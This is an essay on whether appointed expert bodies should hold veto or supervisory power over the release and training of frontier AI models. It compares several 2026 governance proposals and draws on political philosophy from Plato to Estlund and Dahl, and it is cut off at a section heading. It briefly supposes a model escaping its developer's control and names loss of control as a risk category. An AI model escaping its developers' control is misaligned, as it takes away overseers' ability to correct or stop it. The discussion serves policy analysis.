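# Giving Appointed Experts Governing Power over Advanced AI: The Case, the Evidence and the Political Obstacles

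## What it would mean to give experts power over AI

Proposals to give experts power over artificial intelligence would move certain decisions about the most capable AI systems from company executives and elected politicians to people appointed for their expertise. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, and modern democracies have long let unelected central bankers set interest rates and unelected regulators decide which medicines pharmacies may sell. AI became a current example in the summer of 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for outside control of their own companies' products. The plans cover frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that make them.

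Who may stop a frontier developer from releasing a finished model if tests show that it can find security flaws in widely used software? The model could help somebody break into a hospital's computers, but it could equally help the people who defend those computers, because they have to find the same flaws before they can repair them.

Something close to this happened. Anthropic reported in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced the company to pull two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules or protocol,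 according to Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same outcome, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. During the dispute, Axios observed in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that Washington now had the power to stop a frontier model but no clear answer about who should make that decision or on what evidence.

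In that case a government department said no. The alternative is an expert body, whose members are chosen for their knowledge or judgement rather than elected by popular vote. Such a body has binding power if others must obey its decisions. A legislature usually grants that power through delegation, in which those who hold authority transfer a decision to someone else, normally with limits and a way to take it back. For example, a legislature that delegates the release decision can still rewrite the statute the following year.

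### Who chooses the experts

How decision-makers are chosen is separate from how much power they hold, though people often confuse the two. Jurors are chosen largely by chance and can send a defendant to prison, while a panel of Nobel laureates may have no power beyond publishing a letter. The complaint that nobody elected the experts is about how they are chosen, but it is much stronger when they give orders than when they give advice.

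Specialised officials can be elected, as insurance commissioners are in some US states. Politicians usually appoint national regulators. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a US regulator for frontier AI run by a panel of commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. In scientific academies, existing members elect new ones. This leaves the judgement of competence to the people best able to make it, but it also lets a profession keep selecting people who share its opinions. Civil services select people by examinations and career records. Decision-makers can also be chosen by lot from the population, a method called sortition, which ignores expertise.

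A lottery can also choose among people who have already qualified. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies rate the outside evaluators who test AI models and then assign the highly rated ones to developers at random. This is meant to guard against capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cites a study from the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and her co-authors. Auditors systematically under-reported pollution when firms chose and paid them, and reported more truthfully when they were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Credentials alone evidently did not make the audits reliable, since reporting improved once firms no longer chose and paid the auditors.

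Independence usually means that a body is protected from political instruction, dismissal and budget pressure. One common legal device is removal protection, a rule that officials can lose their posts only for misconduct or unfitness, not for disagreeing over policy. But protecting a body from politicians can make it more dependent on industry. Funding an agency through industry fees, for example, protects it from a hostile budget committee but may make it afraid of the firms that pay them.

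### How much power they would hold

"Power over AI" can mean at least six things, which run here from weakest to strongest.

1. Advice. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel to advise the EU's AI Office and national authorities, as Jaganathan (2026) noted in *Daily Briefing*. The panel advises and the officials decide.
2. Published assessment. Experts test a model and tell the public what they found. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for US regulation in which the evaluator cannot block deployment, a point that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) singles out. The assessment matters only if customers or legislators react to it.
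3. Certification. Experts declare that a product or a firm meets a standard, and somebody else attaches consequences to the certificate. A buyer might refuse uncertified models, for example, or an insurer might charge more for them.
4. Veto over release. In the United States no new airliner design may carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it. An AI regulator with the same power could keep a finished model off the market.
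5. Authority to stop training. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes a law that would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could then step in before there is any model to release.
6. General rule. Experts govern across the board, on taxes and war as well as on AI. Mario Monti's cabinet of non-politicians, which took office in Italy in 2011, is about as near as a modern democracy has come, and it needed the confidence of parliament throughout.

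Much of the current debate is about whether experts who certify AI models should also be able to veto them. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a private expert body may test models, investigate failures and recommend action, but that a federal supervisor should have the final word on whether a company may build, release or sell a model.

Political theorists have three words for arrangements towards the top of the scale. Technocracy is government in which technical experts make the decisions because of their expertise. Epistocracy is broader and covers any system that gives more political power to people who know more. A law that gave graduates a second vote would be epistocratic even though it put no expert body in charge. Guardianship is the American political scientist Robert Dahl's name for rule by a qualified minority who are not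 answerable to voters.

Most current proposals for AI would give experts a limited veto over the release of a small class of models, rather than a general power to rule. An objection to guardianship therefore doesn't automatically count against an FAA for AI, and a good record in aviation safety wouldn't show that experts should govern a country.

### Fact and value in a release decision

Deciding whether to release a model involves several decisions. Someone has to decide which models are dangerous enough to need review, which tests they must take and what score counts as failure. A model that fails might still be released to vetted partners, or only to domestic customers. Someone also has to decide when to withdraw a model already in use. The much larger decisions are whether a developer must stop training and whether the whole industry should slow down.

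Each of these involves questions of fact and questions of value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers agree that a release would raise the chance of a major attack on hospitals within a year from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. That is a factual estimate, which experts can argue about with evidence, and one can check their accuracy over many such estimates. Whether the extra percentage point is too much is a question of value, on which a specialist in computer security has no special standing. The answer depends on what the release is worth to everyone else, and on whether the patients who bear the risk are also the people who gain. Two testers could agree on the 3 per cent and still disagree about the release, and no further test would settle their disagreement.

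One simple way to divide the work is for elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable and for experts to measure whether a given model exceeds it. The company heads talk as if they accept something like this. Hassabis writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that questions about values and economic models for a world with advanced AI should not be left to technologists alone. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

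In practice, technical questions are hard to separate from value judgements. Anthropic would allow action against a model that poses a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards switched on. Whoever sets the threshold for "significant" decides how much danger the public should accept. Choosing what to measure also involves values. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, predict that the public would not trust a body that examined only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They also say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models reach the top score on a test, which then can't distinguish between them, and published results often leave out the uncertainty. When the experts don't know, someone must still decide whether doubt counts for or against release, which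 is also a value judgement.

Hassabis's own plan contains the clearest example of a decision that measurement alone cannot settle. He would let an expert body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide whether it was necessary. A slowdown postpones new medicines as well as new dangers, so whoever decides would have to weigh one against the other.

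### Four designs from the summer of 2026

Amodei published his plan first of the three, on 10 June 2026, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as Anthropic's summary page. Altman's op-ed followed on 1 July and Hassabis's text on 14 July. A fourth design had appeared in May, when two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School proposed supervising AI developers the way governments supervise banks. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that is hostile to the idea, quotes that design's main provisions.

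| Design | Who would sit | Who would choose them | What they could order | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: standards body | A board with an independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Hassabis does not say | Nothing binding at first; later, no US release without a pass | The federal overseer |
| Amodei: federal agency | Agency officials, relying on government or authorised private testers | No procedure given for the agency; developers could engage private testers | Fines, a halt to further releases, limits on models already in use | Courts |
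| Altman: international forum | Government representatives, independent technical experts and others | Governments, presumably, for their own representatives | Standards, with access to the technology for those who follow them | Governments, in effect, by declining to take part |
| Wharton professors: AI supervisor | Agency heads and an expert staff | The Senate would confirm the heads | Inspection on the banking model, with access to confidential information | The president, by removing the heads |

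Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare stresses that the government must approve such rules and can modify them. The AI body would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before entering the US market.

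Most of the money would come from industry. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. During the 2008 financial crisis, that arrangement damaged public trust. FINRA addresses the problem by having more public governors than industry governors. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would spend industry money on shared testing equipment and none of it on writing standards.

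The missing appointment rule seems to be the bigger gap. Hassabis told Axios that he wants winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, on the board. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared that award for 2018. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could bring catastrophe, while LeCun has dismissed that fear, so whoever chooses which laureates serve can strongly influence what the board decides.

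Amodei wants the government itself to hold the veto. His essay compares frontier models to aircraft and limits the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Axios, in *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, described the plan as an agency that could block a release "from Day 1". That description goes further than Anthropic's text, which lists several options for the blocking power and says governments could begin with a lighter approach.

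Under one option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, but only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk in the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation. This protects developers from a vindictive official, but it leaves the central factual judgement with the developer and an evaluator the developer may have hired, which is uncomfortably close to the Gujarat arrangement. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests the random assignment described earlier as a remedy.

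Altman's forum would set standards, publish expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. He cites aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents. After the G7 summit in June, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the United States would lead the process and that standards could be a way to keep access to frontier models (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026).

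Control over access to frontier models gives leverage over countries that want to use them. It is less clear how this would restrain a developer that already has such a model, although Altman presents the forum as a check on the labs as well. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the companies' offer on condition that civil society helps set the standards and that the resulting standards are binding.

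All three plans come from firms that the new body would regulate. Axios points out that large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it harder to qualify. On this account, regulatory capture could begin while the rules are being drafted, before any regulator takes office.

The Wharton professors start from bank supervision instead. They argue that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone and change too fast for one-time approval, and that frontier developers resemble them. Bank examiners often work inside the institutions they oversee and see information that a bank could never safely publish. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as giving regulatory staff information-gathering powers and wide discretion, at times with limited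 accountability. It would allow this only where no other form of regulation could do the job, supervision could, and the goal outweighs the risk of giving officials such discretion. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, and treats regulatory capture as the characteristic failure of this kind of regulation.

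The blog A Plebe's Site objects that examiners overlooked elementary mistakes at banks that failed in 2023. Going by the rankings in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026), the three banks that regulators closed that spring are three of the four biggest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. These failures show that supervisors can miss a danger or act on it too late, but they are weak evidence about supervision as a whole because they do not show how many other failures the same supervisors prevented. The blog's other objection is that government staff would leak or lose the developers' secrets. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour an expert body, have a similar concern. They expect any institution with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

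Of the four designs, the Wharton one is the most explicit about political control. Industry fees would fund the supervisor, and its expert staff would be insulated from day-to-day political pressure, but the president could remove its heads. An examiner could therefore report that a model is dangerous without fear of the White House, while the head who decided how to respond would still have reason to fear removal.

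## Philosophical arguments for and against rule by experts

The argument for giving experts power over AI has three premises.

1. Some people know much better than others what a frontier model can do and what would follow from releasing it.
2. Good decisions matter most where nobody can undo a bad one, and some decisions about AI are of that kind.
3. Where nobody can undo a bad decision, the people who know better should make it.

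If all three are true, experts should make those decisions about AI. The first two are mostly factual claims, while the third is a moral claim and the one philosophers have disputed most.

Plato gave the oldest version of the argument for rule by experts in the *Republic*, using a story about a ship. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is slightly deaf and short-sighted and knows little about sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has studied navigation and they deny that anyone can teach it. They drug the owner, take over the ship, and dismiss the one man who understands stars and winds as a useless stargazer. The owner stands for the people, the sailors for their politicians, and the stargazer for the philosopher.

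John Stuart Mill took a milder position in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), arguing that everyone should have a voice, but that an equal voice was "a totally different proposition" (quoted in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*). He would have given extra votes to foremen, bankers, professionals and graduates, though never so many that the educated could outvote everybody else combined. Graduates of some British universities did have a second vote, in separate university constituencies, until a 1948 law abolished them. Mill also wanted a commission of experts to draft all legislation, which parliament could pass or reject but not rewrite. That proposal is closer to the current plans for AI than his better-known voting scheme.

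The American philosopher Jason Brennan makes the most developed modern case in his book *Against Democracy* (2016) and an earlier article, *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). The article starts from three imaginary juries. One ignores the trial and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the last convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. Defendants would owe such juries no obedience, and Brennan thinks the same holds for government decisions made in these ways. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the decision is made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made incompetently by any body.

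This principle applies to each decision separately. Good verdicts in other trials don't excuse a careless one, even if that verdict happens to be correct. A president who blocked a model because of a feud with its maker would therefore violate the principle even if the model was dangerous.

Brennan mainly argues against universal suffrage, and he would make voters pass an exam. But *Against Democracy* also describes a system in which everyone keeps the vote and the elected legislature still makes laws, while a council of people who have passed a competence test can block laws but not make them. An expert body with a veto over the release of AI models would be a narrow version of that council.

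### Whether some people know better

The first premise is hard to deny on technical matters. A virologist can tell whether a model's answer would help somebody grow a dangerous pathogen, and most voters can't. How well AI specialists predict AI's effects on society is a separate question, which their past predictions can help answer. But Plato's argument requires experts to have more than technical knowledge. In 1956 the British philosopher Renford Bambrough pointed out that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the choice of port belongs to the people who hired him. Plato could ignore this difference because he thought philosophers also knew the right destination.

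Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that even on questions of means, a large and varied group can know more than a few experts. She bases part of her case on a theorem that the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published in 2004.

Hong and Page imagine a problem with a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, one of which is the best. A problem-solver starts at some solution and searches until she can't find a better one, so she never ends with a worse solution than she started with. Hong and Page then assume that every solver gets stuck at some solution short of the best, that no such solution stops them all, and that one solver has the highest average result. From these assumptions they prove that if a large enough pool of solvers is drawn at random, a random team from the same population can outperform an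 equally large team of the pool's best individuals.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are four ways to secure a model, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Alice finds 4 if she starts at 1 or 2, but if she starts at 3 she stays there. Bob finds 4 if he starts at 3, and otherwise stays where he is. If every starting point is equally likely, Alice averages 3.75 and Bob 2.75. In a large pool with equal numbers of Alices and Bobs, the ten best individuals are all Alices. As a team they still get stuck when they start at 3, so they also average 3.75. Ten people picked at random include at least one Alice and one Bob in 1,022 cases out of 1,024, and any team with both always reaches 4.

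The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has almost no bearing on diversity in real life. The best team loses because its members are all copies of one person, which would not be true of a real panel, and the random team wins because the assumptions guarantee that, for every obstacle, somebody in the population can get past it. Her criticism of the proof seems right to me. The proof gives no reason to expect random citizens to do better than specialists chosen for their different blind spots.

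In *Against Democracy*, Brennan uses Thompson's criticism and adds that the theorem, even taken at face value, would favour a large and varied group of competent people as much as it favours the whole electorate. He also dismisses the "miracle of aggregation", the idea that ignorant votes cancel each other out and leave the decision to an informed minority. He reports that most democratic theorists no longer think such models describe real elections.

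The theorem also assumes that everybody ranks the solutions in the same way. More problem-solving won't help a team that disagrees about which solutions are better. Landemore has a better argument that doesn't need the theorem. She argues that nobody knows in advance which perspectives the next political problem will require, so it is safer to exclude no one. This has some force for AI, because a new model's harms may turn up where no specialist thought to look, but much less for a question like whether a model helps with pathogens, where it is fairly clear which skills the testers need.

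### Irreversible errors and the precedent of nuclear weapons

A common defence of democracy is that voters can remove a bad government and repair the damage. The second premise is about damage they can't repair. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may have a copy, and a new government can't recall them all. A decision to wait is often easier to reverse because the developer can release the model later, but a patient whom the model could have helped may die in the meantime.

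Long before AI, Robert Dahl asked whether a technology too dangerous and too complicated for voters justifies handing power to guardians. As early as 1953, he wrote in an essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016) that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. His fullest answer is the short book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture taken from the book, sets out the argument step by step.

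Dahl took the case for guardianship seriously. Guardianship has appealed to people since Plato and Confucius, and Lenin's vanguard party was a version of it. Brutal regimes have used it as an excuse, but Dahl thought this did not refute it, because the same objection would refute democratic ideals. Nuclear weapons were the best case for guardianship, because few subjects were as complex, none had such large consequences, and the scientists and officers who managed the weapons seemed to have both the knowledge and the public spirit that guardians need.

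Dahl replied that the hardest nuclear questions were moral. He listed five: whether nuclear war could ever be justified, whether it was permissible to threaten one to deter an enemy, when anyone should use the weapons, which targets were allowed, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. If Soviet missiles were already in flight, for example, should the United States fire back, and for what purpose other than revenge? An engineer's training helps in calculating how many people a warhead would kill, but not in deciding whether to launch it.

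He saw no reason to think that the small circle who made nuclear policy had special moral ability. He suspected that their expertise, which was of a different kind, might even dull their moral sense. He cited Paul Bracken, whose study of nuclear command found that strategists avoided asking how anyone would actually use the weapons because the question seemed insane.

A defender of guardianship could answer that the guardians should then study ethics as well. Dahl thought specialists would still have three weaknesses. First, becoming an expert in one thing means staying ignorant of others. Second, no single science combines moral and technical understanding. Dahl suggested testing anyone who claimed to have such a science by asking them to state their policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field mark the answers. Third, technical judgements often rest on untested assumptions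 about how the world works. Ordinary people tend to believe that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, and Dahl thought nuclear planners would have benefited from more of that belief.

He gave some good examples. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later suggested going back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of North American air defence had no reliable backup power. The official in charge of the "Football", the locked case with the president's launch codes, wrote that no president he served had been able to open it.

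The last example also counts against elected politicians, since presidents held the authority but apparently knew very little about how to use it. It still undermines the idea that a system run by experts works smoothly as long as politicians stay away.

Dahl's discussion of risk is the part of his argument that applies best to AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one strategy carries a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone in a country, and another carries a 4 per cent chance of a war that kills a quarter of them. The expected number of deaths is the same. Choosing between the strategies depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a quarter, and Dahl concluded that such a choice has no expert answer. He also cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people reversed their choice between two treatment programmes when the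 experimenters reworded the same odds. Sophisticated respondents reversed their choice as often as naive ones.

Guardians might also fail to pursue the public good. Dahl distinguished delegation from what he called alienated authority, which the public can't take back. Plato's guardians would have alienated authority, so a people who regretted appointing them could only revolt. Dahl added that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify such rulers, train them or dismiss those who turn out badly. He considered an imperfect democracy a misfortune but an imperfect authoritarian government abominable.

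The AI plans from the summer of 2026 would only delegate authority, but Dahl thought delegation could turn into guardianship without anyone changing the law. In a passage that appears in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy*, he asks what happens if citizens don't know enough even to judge the terms on which they can safely delegate. They then lose control in practice, even though elections continue. This is a serious problem for an AI regulator that works largely from confidential information. If voters and legislators can't tell a good regulator from a bad one, the power to repeal its statute gives them little control over it.

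*Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) summarises the alternative to rule by experts that Dahl proposed in the book. Citizens would get information on public issues through interactive television, at whatever level of difficulty suited them. Commissions of scholars would describe the options and their likely consequences. Professional associations and academies would appoint the scholars, so that the government could not. Dahl admitted that he worried about bringing the guardians back in disguise.

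His other proposal was the "minipopulus", a group of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would spend a year on one issue with scholars to advise them and then rank the alternatives. They could not make law, but officials who disagreed would have to explain why. The aim was to find out what the public would think if it had time to learn. A year is far too long to decide on a single release, for which Hassabis's plan gives testers 30 days, but it is long enough to advise on how much risk a release should be allowed to carry.

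Shaveko does not share Dahl's view of moral competence. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, he argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and he questions universal suffrage on that ground. He may be right about the virtues, but the people who have them would still need to be found, and Dahl's scepticism about that seems justified.

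*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* raises a difficulty that Dahl's solution doesn't resolve. Nuclear weapons threaten people everywhere, so control by the voters of one country leaves out most of those at risk. A panel of a thousand Americans chosen by lot would likewise leave out most of the people at risk from a model that anyone in the world could use.

### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that experts wouldn't have the right to rule even if they knew best on moral as well as technical questions. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know better answers than others. But he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy.

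Although people do what their doctors tell them, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A nutritionist who knows exactly what somebody ought to eat still can't force them to eat it.

Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to create duties by giving commands. A state's commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. If a regulator with authority orders a developer to withhold a model, the developer has a moral duty to obey. If the order is also legitimate, the state may punish the developer for refusing.

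Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Without this restriction, a single fanatic could block the justification of any government. People who think their race should rule others have a disqualified point of view, so their objections carry no weight. But a qualified point of view can still be mistaken. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he does.

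Estlund had tried out the argument in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had written about the ignorance of voters. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund conceded that one can correct for the known biases of educated people, such as those of class and race. But he said they might also share undiscovered biases, which could outweigh the benefit of their education. He claimed only that a reasonable person could suspect this, which was enough for his argument.

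There are obvious grounds for suspecting AI experts of bias. Many have worked for frontier developers or own shares in those companies, and people who devote their careers to a technology may think unusually well or unusually badly of it. The split among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shows that even Turing Award laureates don't agree about whose judgement to trust.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason for obedience than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund had already said in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be legitimate bosses and that a majority bosses people too. He objected only to "because I know best" as a reason for obedience.

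Estlund doesn't think that fairness alone makes majority rule legitimate either. Tossing a coin treats everyone equally, since no one can affect the outcome, but nobody would accept being governed that way. Democracy therefore has to make reasonably good decisions as well as be acceptable. This means that Estlund can't ignore evidence that elected politicians handle a technology such as AI badly.

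The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that the acceptability test would rule out every political arrangement, including democracy, because reasonable people can object to any of them. *Estlund on Epistocracy* makes the more limited criticism that Estlund's argument blocks only some forms of expert rule.

Brennan's cleverer reply avoids the fallacy altogether. He claims only that ignorance or unreasonableness can disqualify people from holding power, not that knowledge entitles anyone to it, and he calls this the anti-authority tenet. He also accepts a version of Estlund's acceptability test and admits that a voter exam would probably fail it. Restricting the vote may therefore be unjust, but Brennan considers it less unjust than letting incompetent people decide matters of life and death.

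This makes the third premise easier to defend but much less useful in arguing for an expert body, since incompetence can disqualify experts too. Nguyen and colleagues warned that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. A regulator that blocks a model because of a bad test has also made an incompetent decision. Brennan's principle gives a reason to take certain decisions away from certain people, but it doesn't establish who should make them instead.

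*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority exists to make up for other people's unreliable judgement, and that it works only if deciding whether to obey the expert doesn't raise much the same problems as deciding the original question. Pilots easily meet this condition because passengers can see that planes usually land safely. It is harder to meet for AI, because someone who can't judge whether a model is dangerous may also be unable to judge which of two eminent experts who disagree about it is right.

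I think Estlund's argument defeats experts who claim power simply because they are experts. It is much weaker against an agency authorized by statute, which can answer "what makes you boss?" by pointing to a vote in the legislature. Brennan quotes Estlund as granting that giving the right issues to the right experts would lead to better decisions. The difficulty is publicly justifying the choice of issues and experts.

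### Political equality

Other philosophers object to expert rule because it treats people unequally, whatever its results. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice, make mistakes about each other's interests, and tend to confuse what is good for themselves with what is good for everyone. A society that gives some people a larger say therefore lets their biases count for more. Christiano also thinks justice requires equal treatment that everyone can see, and people with less say could reasonably conclude that their interests matter less.

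Niko Kolodny argues in his articles *Rule Over None* (2014) that people have a claim not to be the social inferiors of others. They risk becoming inferiors when they must obey decisions that others had more opportunity to influence, even if the decisions are excellent. On this view, a benevolent panel of computer scientists could wrong people even if it never harmed them.

Brennan answers in *Against Democracy* that the vote signifies equal status only because societies have decided that it should. He argues that a person without an electrician's licence isn't a second-class citizen, and that people could learn to see a voting licence the same way. This seems too quick. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting, so Americans have good reason to see a voter exam as a judgement about who counts as a full citizen.

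However, an expert veto over a few AI models takes away nobody's vote, and Christiano leaves room for a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and specialists work out the means. The strength of the equality objection then depends mainly on whether the experts stick to means and whether representatives of equal citizens can overrule them. It also matters that the veto would replace a system in which a handful of executives decide what to release and most of the public has no say over them.

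### When legislators may hand over a decision

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets several conditions on when a democracy may give authority to officials whom voters can't remove. Three matter most here. Legislators must be able to state a clear goal, so that the public can see whether the agency achieves it. The agency must not have to make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. And elected politicians must face a problem of commitment, meaning that they would find it hard to keep a promise that most people want them to keep.

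The standard example is inflation. Voters want stable prices, but a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates, so parliament sets a target and lets a central bank pursue it. Tucker doesn't think expertise alone justifies independence, because experts can advise a minister in public and leave the decision to her.

To limit help with biological weapons, a statute could forbid the release of any model that more than doubles the proportion of untrained people who can complete the key steps in making a dangerous pathogen. An expert body would design and run a trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and decide what score counts as a failure.

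The goal is clear, because almost everybody wants to prevent such attacks and the legislature has said how much extra danger it will tolerate. Some value choices remain. For instance, a strict test will deny help to honest biology students, but that is a modest burden on a fairly small group. There is also a commitment problem, because by the time a popular model fails its test, the developer has customers waiting and a government that wants to stay ahead of other countries may be looking for a reason to make an exception.

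This decision passes Tucker's three conditions, provided that the legislature sets the "more than doubles" threshold itself rather than leaving it to the experts. It is weaker on another of his conditions, that the agency's methods should be known to work. If testers can't yet measure the effect reliably, the legislature should plan to revisit the rule after a few years of results.

A halt to all frontier training looks very different. Some people would want it to last until researchers can prove that the next models are safe, others until governments have caught up, and others would oppose it altogether. Like Hassabis's slowdown, a halt would delay new medicines, but it would also hurt workers and investors in one industry, may protect workers in others, and could help any country that doesn't take part. Deciding who should bear these harms, and for how long, is a choice about values and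 distribution on a very large scale.

The halt meets the commitment condition, perhaps more clearly than the weapons test does. Politicians might sincerely promise to stop at the first serious warning and then find stopping too expensive when it came. But meeting this condition can't be enough, because governments also find it hard to keep promises about taxes, and few people would let an independent agency set taxes.

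The weapons threshold passes this test. The general halt fails it, but legislators could still use experts in a halt if they made the major choices beforehand. A law might order a 90-day stop whenever an expert body certified that a model had escaped its developer's control, and require a legislative vote to extend it. The experts would then decide only whether the escape had happened.

The line is easy to cross in practice, and Unver (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, argues that the EU's AI Act has already crossed it. Industry and technical specialists dominate the bodies that write the Act's standards, and a company that follows those standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Technical committees therefore decide much of what counts as acceptable risk, though legislators may not have intended this.

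In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), philosopher Seth Lazar and former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that citizens should decide whether they want anyone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a median human. This is the decision that matters most to them, and even a perfectly designed regulator would leave it out. They argue that public debate has been about rules to make the technology safer, when the first question should be whether to build it. AGI would reshape everybody's life, but at present a few people at a few companies are making the choice. Inviting public comments on their models doesn't solve this, because the companies still decide what to ask. If the public did choose to build AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public project alongside the private ones.

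They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. The example is encouraging but not a close match, since no industry had invested tens of billions of dollars in cloning people and no government expected cloning to help it win wars. It is also unclear how a vote in one country could settle the matter for the rest. Still, their argument exposes a gap in Tucker's plan to reserve the largest choices for elected legislators, because companies will make those choices if legislators don't.

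Lazar and Pascal also point out that if AGI turned out to be better than humans at governing, people would be strongly tempted to let it make the rules, and later to let it choose society's priorities as well. Anyone who accepts the third premise of the argument for expert rule without limits would have trouble objecting, because AGI would then have the most expertise.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would let AI systems work out policies as long as people set the goals and keep a means of control. Lazar and Pascal doubt that such control would last, since decades of experience with automation suggest that people who are supposed to supervise a machine stop doing it properly.

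## Models of when delegation helps and when politicians allow it

Tucker's condition that politicians must face a commitment problem comes from economics, where the problem is called time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the most attractive when it is time to act. Time inconsistency matters for AI because it is a reason to take a decision away from politicians even if they mean well and know as much as the experts. Other economic models make less flattering assumptions about politicians, and some also explain why politicians so often refuse to delegate.

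### Promises that are hard to keep

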